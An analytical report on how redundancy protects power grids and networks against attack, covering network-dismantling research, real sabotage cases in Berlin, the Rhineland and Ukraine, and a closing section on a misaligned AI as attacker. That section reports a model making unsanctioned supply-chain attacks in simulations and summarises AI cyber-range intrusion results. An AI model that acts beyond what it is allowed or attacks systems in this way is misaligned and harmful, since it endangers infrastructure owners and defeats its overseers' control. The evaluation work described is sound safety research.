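Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, scored each node by its own links and those of the nodes around it. In the simplest version, a node's score is its number of links minus one, multiplied by the sum of the same quantity over its neighbours. A hub whose 20 neighbours have no other links scores zero. A node with only three links, each to a hub with 20 links, scores 2 × (19 + 19 + 19) = 114. The method removes the node with the highest score, then recalculates the remaining scores because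 every removal changes them.

In random networks, removing nodes by the best of the simpler rankings still left 50% to 60% of the nodes connected at the point where an ideal order would have broken the network up. On a map of Twitter users, breaking up the largest cluster took about 50% more removals with the simpler rankings than with the new score. Many of the hubs were linked to each other, so removing one after another did little extra damage. Some weakly connected users who joined several hubs mattered more.

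This partly supports the pessimists, because an owner who protects only the hubs may miss the nodes that hold the network together. But defenders can use the same calculation to decide what to reinforce. Morone and Makse tested the calculation as a way to choose whom to vaccinate, using a network of phone contacts among 14 million people in Mexico.

More recent methods use machine learning. *Learning Network Dismantling Without Handcrafted Inputs* (2025) describes a model trained to take apart small artificial networks and then applied to real ones. It broke one real social network into small components by removing 7% of the nodes. *Deep-learning-aided dismantling of interdependent networks* (2026) extends the approach to systems that combine several networks. Removing some of the nodes its model selected did little damage at first but left the system prone to rapid breakdown when more nodes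 were removed.

So far, learning-based methods have not consistently beaten the best older ones. *NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 learning-based methods with 18 older ones on 185 networks, the largest with about 1.7 million nodes. It measured how many removals each method needed to reduce the largest cluster to a tenth of the network. All of these methods start from a complete map of the network, which a real attacker may not have.

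### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need communications to coordinate their output, and communications equipment needs power. A failure in either network can therefore spread to the other and back. In 2010 Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, with the 2003 Italian blackout as their motivating example.

The model has two networks of equal size. Each node in one is paired with a single node in the other, and neither works without its partner. When some nodes in the first network fail, their partners fail too. This may split the second network, and any nodes outside its largest cluster stop working. Their partners in the first network then fail, and the process continues until no more nodes are lost.

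If both are random networks with an average of c links per node, the share of nodes still working at the end, x, satisfies

x = p(1 − e^(−cx))²

where p is the share that survived the initial failure. A single network has the same equation without the square. The square appears because a node now has to belong to the largest cluster in both networks.

With an average of four links per node, a single network can lose 75% of its nodes at random before its largest cluster disappears, but the coupled pair can lose only about 39%. The coupled pair also collapses more abruptly, whereas the cluster in a single network shrinks gradually to nothing. Just before the threshold, about 31% of the pair's nodes are still working, and a slightly larger initial failure brings down all of them.

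*The Failure Tolerance of Mechatronic Software Systems to Random and Targeted Attacks* (Kasthurirathna, Dong and colleagues, 2013) summarises research showing that a very uneven distribution of links makes a single network less vulnerable to random failure but makes interdependent networks more vulnerable to it. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and then it is only as safe as that node. The same research found that adding connections between networks can weaken the whole system, even if each network benefits separately.

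In the model, each system depends completely on the other and has no reserves. But a communications centre with batteries can keep working for a while without the grid, and a power station with local controls may run without the centre. Extra lines within the grid would not make the two systems less dependent on each other. Where systems rely on each other, this favours separating them over simple duplication.

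### The internet's hubs may be at its edge

The formula for fc uses only the number of links at each node and assumes that the nodes are connected at random. In 2005 John Doyle, David Alderson and colleagues argued in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* that this assumption is misleading, because engineers do not connect routers at random.

A router can handle only a limited amount of traffic, which it can divide among many slow connections or a few fast ones. Providers therefore use routers with many links near the edge of the network, where they gather traffic from many customers. The core consists of fast routers with relatively few links each. Removing one of the routers with the most links cuts off its local customers but leaves the core working.

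Doyle and colleagues found that networks with the same distribution of links can differ greatly in how much they depend on their hubs. When the hubs sat in the middle, the network carried little traffic and depended heavily on them. When the hubs sat at the edge, as engineering constraints suggest, it carried much more traffic and could lose them without breaking up. The researchers argued that the internet's real fragility lies in its protocols, the shared rules by which routers exchange information, because a component that sends false information can do more harm than one that is missing.

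Albert and colleagues mapped whole networks rather than routers, so their defenders can argue that the limits of a single router do little to restrict how many partners a large provider can have. But this defense weakens the claim that a few points hold the internet together, because disabling a provider means disabling equipment in many places, unless that equipment has a common flaw. *Network Science* also applies the argument to routers and still describes the internet as inherently vulnerable to deliberate attack. Defending that position against Doyle and colleagues would require evidence of where the best-connected routers are and how much traffic they carry.

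### Counting links in a power grid

Power grids fit the scale-free model poorly, as its proponents acknowledge. The 2002 review describes the grid's distribution of links as apparently exponential, which means that very large hubs are rare. *Network Science* gives a power grid a threshold of 61% for random loss, slightly below the 63% expected for a random network of the same size, so the grid lacks the extra tolerance that hubs provide.

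A power grid can fail even while it remains connected. Electricity divides among all available paths from a power station to a customer according to their electrical properties, rather than taking the shortest route. When a line is lost, its power shifts to other lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. The number of lines at a substation can be a poor guide to its importance, since one with many lines may carry little power and one with few may be essential on a hot afternoon.

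The North American blackout of August 2003 was a failure of this kind. According to *Network Science*, an overloaded line touched a tree in Ohio, and a software fault kept an alarm from alerting operators to redistribute power. A normally manageable failure then shut down more than 508 generating units and left about 55 million people without electricity. The initial line was not a hub, so a list of the best-connected nodes would not have identified the danger.

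In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010), Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack tested how well measures based on a power grid's links indicate this risk. They simulated random failures and targeted attacks on 40 areas of the eastern US grid and on a standard test grid. They then compared two such measures, average path length and the loss of connections between generators and customers, with the size of the blackout in a model of cascading failure.

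Targeted attacks did more damage than random failures on all three measures, which supports the network scientists' general point. But which kind of attack was worst depended on the measure, and the measures were only mildly correlated in individual simulations. Hines and colleagues concluded that relying on links alone can mislead. An owner who chose which substations to protect by ranking their links could spend money on the wrong ones.

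Network scientists recognised part of this problem early on. The 2002 review says that the experiments it describes are static, because they leave out the traffic that shifts to a lost node's neighbours. Later models include this effect, and *Network Science* argues that, despite their differences in detail, they predict the same general pattern of many small cascades and a few enormous ones. Records of blackouts in North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China fit this pattern fairly well. The pattern is useful for estimating how often large blackouts occur, but it does not identify the substations whose loss would cause one.

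### The claim about nine substations

The best-known claim that a few points hold a grid together comes from an analysis by FERC, the US energy regulator. In March 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, according to this analysis, losing nine specific substations, out of about 55,000 nationwide, could cause a coast-to-coast blackout on a hot summer day. The newspaper did not name the nine substations.

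The newspaper described the analysis, but FERC never published it, so outside engineers cannot check its model of the grid, its assumptions about operators and protective equipment, or its method for choosing the substations. FERC's acting chair, Cheryl LaFleur, criticised the publication of sensitive information about the grid. The Energy Department's inspector general later concluded that the material should have been classified, but neither response establishes whether the result was correct.

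In the same month, FERC gave some support to a weaker claim, that a small number of substations are unusually important. It ordered NERC to write a standard for the physical protection of critical substations, and said it expected these to be few compared with the number of facilities in the whole system. This does not show that losing nine of them would be enough to black out the country.

The research on hubs cannot support the stronger claim that losing nine substations could cause a national blackout. Nine is about 0.016% of the 55,000 substations, while the textbook's threshold for a power grid under attack is 20%, or 11,000. Losing nine would leave nearly all the others physically connected. A national blackout would require a cascade of overloads and disconnections, which only a model of power flow can predict.

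One reason for caution is that the mainland United States has three largely separate grids, in the east, the west and Texas. A coast-to-coast blackout would require a cascade through each of them, so the nine losses amount to several simultaneous attacks on different systems. Operators can also deliberately cut off some customers to stop a cascade, and the result depends on how quickly the analysis assumed they would do so.

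However, compliance with the N-1 criterion does not refute the claim about nine substations. A substation can contain several transformers and join many lines, so losing one substation may exceed the single loss that the criterion covers. On a fictitious grid studied by Salmeron and colleagues, six attackers could cut off about half of demand. The claim is therefore possible but unproven, and it is weak evidence of how much protection the rest of the grid's redundancy provides.

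### What would settle the question

Independent teams with access to confidential grid data could test the claim without publishing a list of sites. They would need a model that includes power flow, protective equipment and the operators' responses. They would first have to show that it reproduces known blackouts, including the one in 2003. They could then search for which losses of one, two, three or more substations would do the most damage, in different seasons and at different levels of demand.

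The useful result would be a curve showing the share of customers' demand lost as more substations are lost. Comparing the worst sets of substations the teams found with random sets of the same size would show how much more damage an attacker can do by choosing targets. If losing a handful of substations repeatedly blacked out most of each grid, the pessimists would be right that a few points hold it together. If the damage stayed regional and grew roughly in step with the number of substations lost, spare lines and capacity would be providing much of the protection the optimists expect. The teams should also repeat the search after adding lines or protecting the worst set.

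An equivalent test for the internet would use the capacity of each connection instead of the number of links, and measure how much traffic still arrives after routers find new paths. Researchers would have to run it separately for the loss of routers, buildings and providers. The results could differ at each level, because a provider that survives the loss of any one building could still be brought down by a flaw in software that all its buildings run.

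## What attacks on power grids show

Attackers have struck real power grids, and operators and governments have published much of what happened. These cases test redundancy less precisely than a simulation on confidential grid data, because the target, the attacker's skill and the state of the grid differ each time. But they show whether backups failed together, and whether crews restored the spare capacity before anyone struck again.

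### One cable bridge in Berlin

Early on 3 January 2026, arsonists set fire to a bridge that carries power cables across a canal in south-west Berlin. Five high-voltage and ten medium-voltage cables failed within 42 minutes, and about 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses lost power. These figures come from the grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin, and appear in *Stromausfall im Berliner Südwesten am 3. Januar 2026* (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2026), a set of answers to questions from a member of the city's parliament.

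The high-voltage cables met the N-1 criterion, so if one had failed, the others could have carried its load. But they all crossed the canal on the same bridge. The operator pointed out that N-1 does not require geo-redundancy, which means keeping backups in separate locations.

The cables entered service between 1972 and 1983. Stromnetz Berlin had changed its planning rules several years before the fire, and new main lines now either follow separate routes or lie at different heights within one route. Different heights may protect a cable from accidental digging, but they probably do much less against arson. The operator applies these rules only when it replaces or extends cables, so the older parts of the grid change slowly. Projects to give the cables on this bridge a separate route were already under way.

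The bridge was also protected by a high fence with climbing guards, and a structure like a shipping container enclosed one end. In September 2025 an attack on two pylons elsewhere in Berlin had cut power to around 50,000 households, according to IamExpat's *Police investigate power cut affecting 40.000 people in Reutlingen*. The operator then added security at its most critical points, as it explained in Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Härtung der kritischen Infrastruktur* (2026). But because every cable was on one bridge, an intruder had to get past the protection only once.

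The city government responded to questions about this weakness by saying that Berlin's grid is among the most secure in Germany. The average customer lost power for only 8.7 minutes in 2024. That is a good record against ordinary faults, but it is little evidence of how well the grid withstands sabotage. The fire left the affected households without power for roughly 70 hours on average, according to the operator's timeline. Averaged over Berlin's roughly two million households, that is about an hour and a half each, around ten times the 2024 figure.

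### How supply came back

The operator restored supply in stages. The table combines its published counts with simple subtraction, so most of the figures are approximate.

| Time | Households still without power | Share of those affected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January, 06:26 | 45,400 | 100% |
| 4 January, 12:20 | 35,400 | 78% |
| 4 January, 20:25 | 30,400 | 67% |
| 5 January, 19:30 | 27,200 | 60% |
| 6 January, 18:00 | 21,900 | 48% |
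| 7 January, 03:00 | 19,900 | 44% |
| 7 January, 14:10 | A few | Close to 0% |

The early progress came from parts of the grid that did not depend on the bridge. Stromnetz Berlin's *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026) describes how crews reconnected about 10,000 households in one district by digging pits, cutting medium-voltage cables and joining them to other sources of supply. The operator also ran more than 40 large emergency generators, some its own and others from neighbouring grid companies, the fire brigade, the federal civil protection agency and the army.

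Most of the remaining households had to wait until a temporary high-voltage line went into service on 7 January. A second temporary line followed on the evening of 9 January, and the operator said it provided "additional security". For about two days, much of the area probably depended on a single temporary line, and another attack could have cut off its power again.

Supply returned in four days, but rebuilding the original connection takes about a year. Stromnetz Berlin expected to finish by the end of 2026 and to keep adding connections for the area until 2030.

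Bundesakademie für Sicherheitspolitik (2026), the German government's academy for security policy, counts the January fire as the third serious incident around Berlin in two years, after the attack of September 2025 and one in March 2024 that shut down Tesla's car factory outside the city. Each time, it took several days to restore power over substitute lines, which the academy regards as evidence of too little redundancy. But in January there were enough cables to cover any single fault, and a sixth high-voltage cable on the same bridge would have burned with the other five.

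### Five generating units in the Rhineland

On the evening of 1 September 2026, sabotage near a substation west of Cologne cut off five generating units that burn brown coal. The units have a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts and were supplying about 3,000 at the time, according to their operator, RWE (2026). Amprion, which operates the region's transmission grid, stated in *Ausfall von Kraftwerkszuleitungen im Rheinland* (2026) that the public supply was never affected and the system remained stable throughout.

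The five units belong to two power stations, so this was also a common-mode failure. It caused no blackout because the units were a small part of a grid that covers most of continental Europe, and 3,000 megawatts is roughly 1% of what that grid supplies. Power stations in many countries automatically raise their output when generation is suddenly lost, and their owners share nothing with RWE that an attacker near Cologne could reach.

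The grid had less margin than the outcome suggests. Under the European Commission's operating rules, the continental grid keeps enough fast reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, almost exactly what the five units were supplying. If they had been running at full output, their loss would have exceeded that amount by 40%. A loss that large does not automatically cause a blackout, because operators also have slower reserves and can disconnect some customers.

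Three of the five units were running again by 3 September, but *Vollbetrieb erst kommende Woche nach Angriff auf Umspannwerk in Bergheim* (Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, 2026) reported that full operation would not resume until the following week. Until then, the grid had less capacity than usual to absorb another loss.

### Differences between the two attacks

The attacks in these two cases differed in too many ways to show that redundancy fails in cities and works in transmission grids.

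In Berlin, the fire cut the links between the wider grid and its customers. A household has only one local network, so if that network loses its connections, spare power stations elsewhere cannot supply it. The sabotage in the Rhineland cut the links between power stations and the grid, and other stations could take over because customers do not depend on any particular one.

The damage also differed. A short circuit makes protective equipment disconnect a line, and operators can switch the line on again soon after removing the cause, but a burnt cable needs physical repair. Florian Steinke, an electrical engineer at the Technical University of Darmstadt, makes this distinction in *Anschläge auf Umspannwerke* (Steinke, Knodt and colleagues, 2026), comparing the Berlin fire with an attack in Brandenburg on the morning of 1 September. The Brandenburg attack caused two short circuits and briefly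 stopped one generating unit. Steinke thinks the N-1 criterion apparently worked there, since every customer kept their supply.

Finally, the attackers may have had different aims. Police arrested a 48-year-old man on 8 September on suspicion of carrying out the September attacks. Letters claiming responsibility described those attacks as a protest against fossil fuels, and *Germany* (Connor, 2026) quotes one as saying that "generating electricity from fossil fuels is a crime". If the aim was to stop lignite plants, the Rhineland attack largely succeeded even though it caused no blackout. Somebody trying to black out the region might have chosen other targets.

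The Rhineland attack is therefore good evidence that the continental grid can withstand losing 3,000 megawatts of generation on a late-summer evening, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened if the same attacker had tried to cut off customers.

### Regional outages and national blackouts

Martin Braun directs Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Energy Economics and Energy System Technology. In The Insider's *Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany* (2026), he accepts that physical attacks could plausibly cause serious and prolonged outages in individual regions. He considers a lasting national blackout much harder to cause, because several failures would have to coincide, and the remaining grid, the operators and the protective equipment would all have to fail to contain them.

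Braun also rejects the idea that the German system would collapse after losing a fixed number of megawatts or substations. The outcome depends more on which components fail, whether they fail together and how the grid is running at that moment. The same objection applies to the claim that losing nine substations could black out the United States.

His judgement rests largely on connections between regions and countries, so it does not apply to every grid. After the attacks in Germany, an engineering expert warned that simultaneous attacks on major parts of the Irish grid could overwhelm it despite its safety margins (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Ireland could face 'total blackout' after coordinated power grid sabotage, expert warns*).

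The grid's small size is one reason to take the warning seriously. Peak demand on the whole island is a little over 7,000 megawatts, so losing 3,000 megawatts at a busy time would remove about two-fifths of the supply instead of 1%. Undersea cables bring in some power from abroad, but much less than 3,000 megawatts.

Ireland also has less inertia. When supply falls short, the heavy rotors of conventional generators keep spinning for a moment, which makes the grid's frequency fall more slowly and gives reserves time to respond. Wind turbines and solar panels usually provide little inertia. Trinity College Dublin's *Power grids supplied largely by renewable sources experience lower intensity blackouts* found that grids with more wind and solar power tended to have less severe blackouts. But one of its researchers cautioned that Ireland, as a low-inertia island, could be more sensitive than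 the large interconnected systems of America and continental Europe.

Ryan (2026), in *Panic over cyberattacks plays straight into the hands of those behind them*, accepts that hostile actors could cause a blackout across Ireland, but argues that it isn't worth their time and that weather is the bigger risk. Ryan and the engineer may both be right, since the engineer's warning is about what an attack could do rather than how likely it is.

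### California, North Carolina and Poland

Three earlier attacks help separate the effect of spare parts from the effect of shared weaknesses. The table draws on accounts published by the operators and by American and Polish authorities.

| Attack | What was redundant | What was shared | Who lost power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation near San Jose, California, April 2013 | The transformers on the site, and other routes and power stations in the region | All the transformers stood on one site within range of gunfire | Almost nobody |
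| Two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | Other routes that can usually carry power around a damaged site | Both sites were within one attacker's reach on the same evening | About 45,000 customers, some for four days |
| More than 30 wind and solar sites and a heat and power plant in Poland, December 2025 | Many separate generators, and the rest of Poland's power stations | Similar equipment and weaknesses in remote access | Nobody |

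In California, gunfire damaged 17 transformers at once, so the spare transformers on the site gave no protection. The operators rerouted power, called on local power stations and asked customers to use less electricity. Repairs took about four weeks. The attack happened on a spring night, when demand was low. The same loss on a hot afternoon would have left the operators with less spare capacity.

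The attack in North Carolina was simpler but had a much larger effect on customers. Duke Energy, the operator, said it can often reroute power after a storm, but it couldn't do so here and had to repair most of the damage first. Almost the same number of customers lost power as in Berlin, and for almost as long. Both attacks cut the local links that customers depended on, and in both cases the backups were close enough together for one attacker to reach.

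Poland is the clearest example of a shared digital weakness. According to CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, attackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 sites on 29 December 2025. The sites lost contact with the grid operators, but their wind turbines and solar panels kept supplying power because they did not need the damaged equipment from minute to minute. At a heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, security software stopped an attempt to destroy data.

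CERT Polska concluded that the attackers could have interrupted generation at the wind and solar sites, but that losing all their output would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. A single flaw can therefore defeat dozens of backups without causing an outage if the affected sites supply a small enough share of the grid's power. The conclusion would change if the same equipment controlled a third of a country's generation. Digital attacks have also stopped a power plant. TechRadar's *How did Iran manage to knock a UK power generator offline* is about a British generator that was out of service for four days in 2026.

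### A race between strikes and repairs

Redundancy protects against a second attack only after somebody has repaired the damage from the first. Suppose a town has two power lines, either of which is enough. An attacker strikes at unpredictable times, once every 30 days on average, and always disables a line that is working. The town loses power if another strike comes before the first line is back:

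P(another strike before repair) = 1 − e^(−R/T)

R is the repair time and T is the average time between strikes. The table shows the result for different repair times and for a town with a third line, where the attacker needs two more strikes before the first repair is finished.

| Repair time | Chance of an outage with two lines | Chance of an outage with three lines |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 0.07% | Less than 0.0001% |
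| 4 days | 12% | 0.8% |
| 30 days | 63% | 26% |
| 1 year | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

After a first strike, the third line cuts the risk by a factor of about 15 if repairs take four days. If repairs take a year, it makes almost no difference, because the attacker has time for about 12 more strikes.

The calculation favors the defender because the strikes in it come at random. An attacker with two teams could hit both lines on the same night. Fast repair would then shorten the outage but could not prevent it.

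How long a grid can withstand a sustained campaign against many sites depends on how fast attackers destroy equipment and how fast crews replace it. For example, if a grid has 100 large transformers and needs 80, it has a margin of 20. If attacks destroy ten a month and crews replace six, the grid loses four a month and uses up that margin in five months.

- Ten more transformers in a warehouse, if crews can install them quickly enough, extend this to seven and a half months.
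- Replacing eight a month instead of six extends it to ten months.
- Replacing ten a month keeps the grid working for as long as the attacks continue at the same rate.

Utilities can delay a shortage of equipment by storing spares, and can prevent one by replacing damaged equipment faster. But the attacker can respond by striking more often, so a replacement rate that is sufficient one winter may not be sufficient the next.

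Repair crews are also a form of redundancy, and grid companies have planned them as if failures were accidental. Steinke notes that the crews are large enough to handle damage from natural events, which is rare. Attacks may come more often or hit several places at once. If there is only one crew and four sites each take it four days to repair, the last repair finishes on day 16.

### Transformers that take years to replace

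Large transformers are the hardest parts to replace. Manufacturers build many of them to order, and one may weigh several hundred tonnes. The International Energy Agency found in early 2025 that buyers could wait up to four years for the largest, and that waiting times had almost doubled since 2021. The Irish Examiner's *Hybrid attack on Ireland's critical infrastructure 'could cause social collapse'* cites an Irish estimate that replacing a critical station would take 12 to 24 months.

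With such delays, new orders cannot help during an attack that lasts months. If the first new transformers reach the 100-transformer grid described earlier after 24 months, and attacks destroy one a month, the grid needs four spares to keep at least 80 working. If attacks destroy ten a month, it needs 220 spares, more than twice as many transformers as the grid contains. Spares are a realistic answer to sabotage, but they can't keep a grid running through a war without a steady supply of new equipment.

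German companies and researchers have drawn practical conclusions from this. Amprion, which operates more than 200 substations and 11,000 kilometres of lines, considers it impossible to protect every point. Its *Leitplanken für eine resiliente Strominfrastruktur* (2026), published three months before the Rhineland attack, calls for a strategic reserve of critical equipment, secure supplies of transformers, and roads and bridges strong enough to carry them. It also recommends that planners treat resilience as a goal in its own right and allow geo-redundancy for the most critical parts of the grid.

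Keeping all the spares in one warehouse would create a shared weakness, because an attacker could hit them all at once. Amprion proposes storing them in several places. VKU (2026), the association of municipal utilities, proposes a national reserve for blackouts and other crises. Both represent companies that would like someone else to pay at least part of the cost. But Steinke, who does not run a network, also says that German regulation does not specifically provide for the cost of resilience and that a commercially run operator can hardly bear it alone.

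Standard designs would make spares more useful, because one transformer could then replace any of several others. The experts in Steinke and colleagues recommend this. Standardization conflicts with the case for diversity, but it is probably worthwhile for transformers under physical attack. Two different transformers are about equally vulnerable to an explosion, while a spare that fits can save a year or more. For the software that controls the transformer, diversity may well matter more than interchangeability.

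Another approach is to keep some supply going while the main grid is down. ESYS's *Resiliente Stromnetze* (2026), a presentation by Steinke, recommends that local networks prepare to run as emergency islands on diesel generators, renewable sources, batteries and small heat and power plants. These islands would supply critical users, such as mobile phone masts, first. Steinke says Munich can already separate itself from the main grid. Most places could not meet their full demand alone, but he argues that supplying a fifth of it is better than none. In Berlin, an island could have kept care homes and heating pumps running while the city waited for generators from other states.

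### Ukraine from 2022 to 2026

Ukraine's grid has been repeatedly attacked and repaired for longer than any other modern grid. Russia began a sustained campaign against it on 10 October 2022, with volleys of missiles and drones far beyond the means of any saboteur. Ukraine had some advantages. It started with much more generating capacity than it needed, because Soviet planners had built the grid for a larger industrial economy. It had also connected to continental Europe's grid in March 2022.

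In the first winter, Russia aimed mainly at the substations that carry power from large stations to the cities. By spring 2023, the strikes had damaged or destroyed 42 of Ukraine's 94 most important high-voltage transformers, according to an assessment by the United Nations Development Programme and the World Bank.

On 23 November 2022 the strikes caused something close to a national blackout. Every nuclear power station under Ukrainian control lost its connection to the grid, and most consumers lost power. All the stations were reconnected within about two days. This supports Braun's distinction between causing a national blackout and making it last, but it also shows that a heavy enough attack can cause one.

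For a while, crews then repaired the grid faster than strikes damaged it. Crews moved equipment between sites, and foreign governments and companies sent transformers and other parts. Much of the donated equipment did not fit, because Ukraine's main lines run at 330 and 750 kilovolts and most of its western neighbours use other voltages. Even so, Ukraine was exporting electricity again by April 2023, helped by warmer weather and a pause in the large strikes.

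In March 2024 Russia shifted its attacks mainly to thermal and hydroelectric power stations, and Ukraine lost about 9,000 megawatts of generating capacity that spring. By September 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, Ukraine had lost more than two-thirds of its pre-war capacity to destruction, damage or occupation. The agency warned that supply could fall as much as 6,000 megawatts short of peak winter demand of 18,500 megawatts.

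We would expect an adaptive attacker to do this. Crews had learned to restore substations in weeks, so Russia struck machinery that takes years to rebuild. In the formula for the two-line town, this change of target made R longer without Russia having to shorten T.

Ukraine adapted as well. It built concrete shelters around some transformers, and its European neighbours raised the limit on imports from 1,700 to 2,100 megawatts in December 2024. In mid-2024 the government announced a plan to add 1,000 megawatts of small gas-fired units around the country within the year. A missile that could disable a 300-megawatt unit at a large station destroys only a few megawatts at a small one, so the attacker needs many more missiles for the same result. But small units cannot quickly replace everything Ukraine has lost, and many depend on gas.

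From the autumn of 2025, Russia also struck gas production and the plants that supply cities with heat and power. In January 2026 Ukraine's government declared a state of emergency in the energy sector after attacks left thousands of apartment blocks in Kyiv without heating. Gas-fired units of every size share the gas network, so strikes on gas supplies can weaken large and small units at the same time.

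Published figures are not precise enough to compare losses exactly with repairs and replacements, but the broad course of events is clearer. Ukraine has good reason to keep the number of its remaining spares secret, and a transformer counted as damaged may need a week's work or a complete replacement. Spares, repairs and imports kept most people supplied for part of most days through several winters, which a grid without any margin could not have done. They restored the margin faster than Russia destroyed it only in 2023. In September 2026 Steinke still described Ukrainian transformers as the target of repeated, deliberate destruction, and cited this as the reason Europe might need new transformer factories.

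### Attacks that leave no outage

The best-known cases overstate how often redundancy fails, because an attack that cuts off 45,000 households makes news around the world and one that cuts off nobody may not. Suppose saboteurs attack a country's grid 200 times and cause 20 outages, and newspapers report all 20 outages but only 18 of the other 180 attacks. A reader who counted the reports would conclude that 53% of attacks caused an outage, when the true figure is 10%.

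Events in Germany in September 2026 suggest how much sabotage usually goes unnoticed. Police found launching devices near another substation on 3 September, and RWE (2026) reported no effect on its power stations. In Saxony, searches near two substations turned up 21 explosive devices. These finds became public while reporters were closely following a nationwide search for a suspect. In an ordinary month, they might have received only brief local coverage. German police had already recorded hundreds of acts of sabotage against infrastructure, including energy, according to a February 2026 article that accompanies Wehrmann (2026), in *Utilities call for tighter grid security after fresh attacks*. Only a handful caused outages that people outside the area heard about.

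However, most failed attacks are not evidence that redundancy works. If police defuse a device, no line is damaged, so the attack does not test whether other lines could have carried the load. The evidence for redundancy comes from attacks that disabled equipment without cutting off customers' power, as in California and the Rhineland. Operators know of many more such cases than they publish, and they have reasons not to disclose them. When a member of Berlin's parliament asked how many other places in the city had cables bundled together without a separate route, the government declined to answer for security reasons.

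On the other hand, these cases may understate the damage a capable attacker could do. Individuals or small groups carried out most of them, and a hostile state that knows a grid well may be saving its knowledge for a war. Amprion believes that some of the sabotage attempts and drone flights over its sites are meant to test how operators react, in preparation for later attacks. If so, a quiet year is weak evidence of how the grid would withstand an attacker who had finished preparing.

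## What changes if the attacker is a misaligned AI

Redundancy works against human attackers partly because they run short of money, time, skilled help and information. Saboteurs have to travel to each site, and even a state at war has a limited number of missiles. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject, may run short of different things. By December 2026, AI had sharply cut the cost of finding flaws in software and of attacking many computers at once. The evidence is mixed on how patient an AI attacker would be and how much it would know about the defender's plans. Destroying physical equipment usually still takes a person or a machine at the site.

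Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told a model to attack, so it concerns ability more than intent. A little evidence on intent comes from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install, so it targets a weakness that many copies share.

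### Breaking into a hardened network for $168

AISI measures attack skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional research company, with three separate parts, stronger security and no planted way in. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and has to take control of the part that holds the research. The figures below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

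| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

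Some conditions made the task easier than a real attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the machines had automatic protection, but no security team or defensive AI responded to the intrusion. One built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. An error in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines that shielded those services. However, the models could have done better with a larger budget or a person guiding them.

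AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. This matters a great deal if the attacker is a criminal who subscribes to the model, but less if the attacker is a misaligned model, because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not necessarily stop it from pursuing its own aims.

The router error is a small example of how defence in depth can fail, because a single mistake let the attacker skip the first layer. But the test covered only one network, so it does not show whether the same method would work on a network built differently. Twelve successes in 12 runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. If an attacker had that chance of breaching each of four separate networks, independently, it would breach all four 37% of the time. At a few hundred dollars per attempt, though, the attacker could afford to try again.

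Results on real products are less one-sided. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved a challenge in the top grade, "Elite".

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can attack hardened systems without human help, either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many real systems or by devising a new strategy when given only a goal. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, and AISI said its own results supported the rating.

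Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 AISI estimate that the length of security tasks that AI models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Later models did better than the estimate implied. A year-old calculation of an attacker's costs is therefore a poor guide for an owner who relies on those costs for protection.

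### Two flaws behind 70% of websites

In October 2026 the pessimists' worst case seemed about to happen. PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, turned out to have two serious flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the flaws were more than a decade old. Researchers had found worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they stayed in the software. In 2026 the security company Calif developed working attacks with help from AI. Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the largest hosting companies received a fix before the foundation published it on 21 October.

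Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the public fix, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had yet succeeded, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Four days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successes only against decoy servers, which a researcher had set up to make the attack easier.

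Some attacks may have succeeded, but on a scale far short of most of the web. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls. Such claims need some caution, because another security company had just withdrawn its statement tying an attack on a European government agency to PHP.

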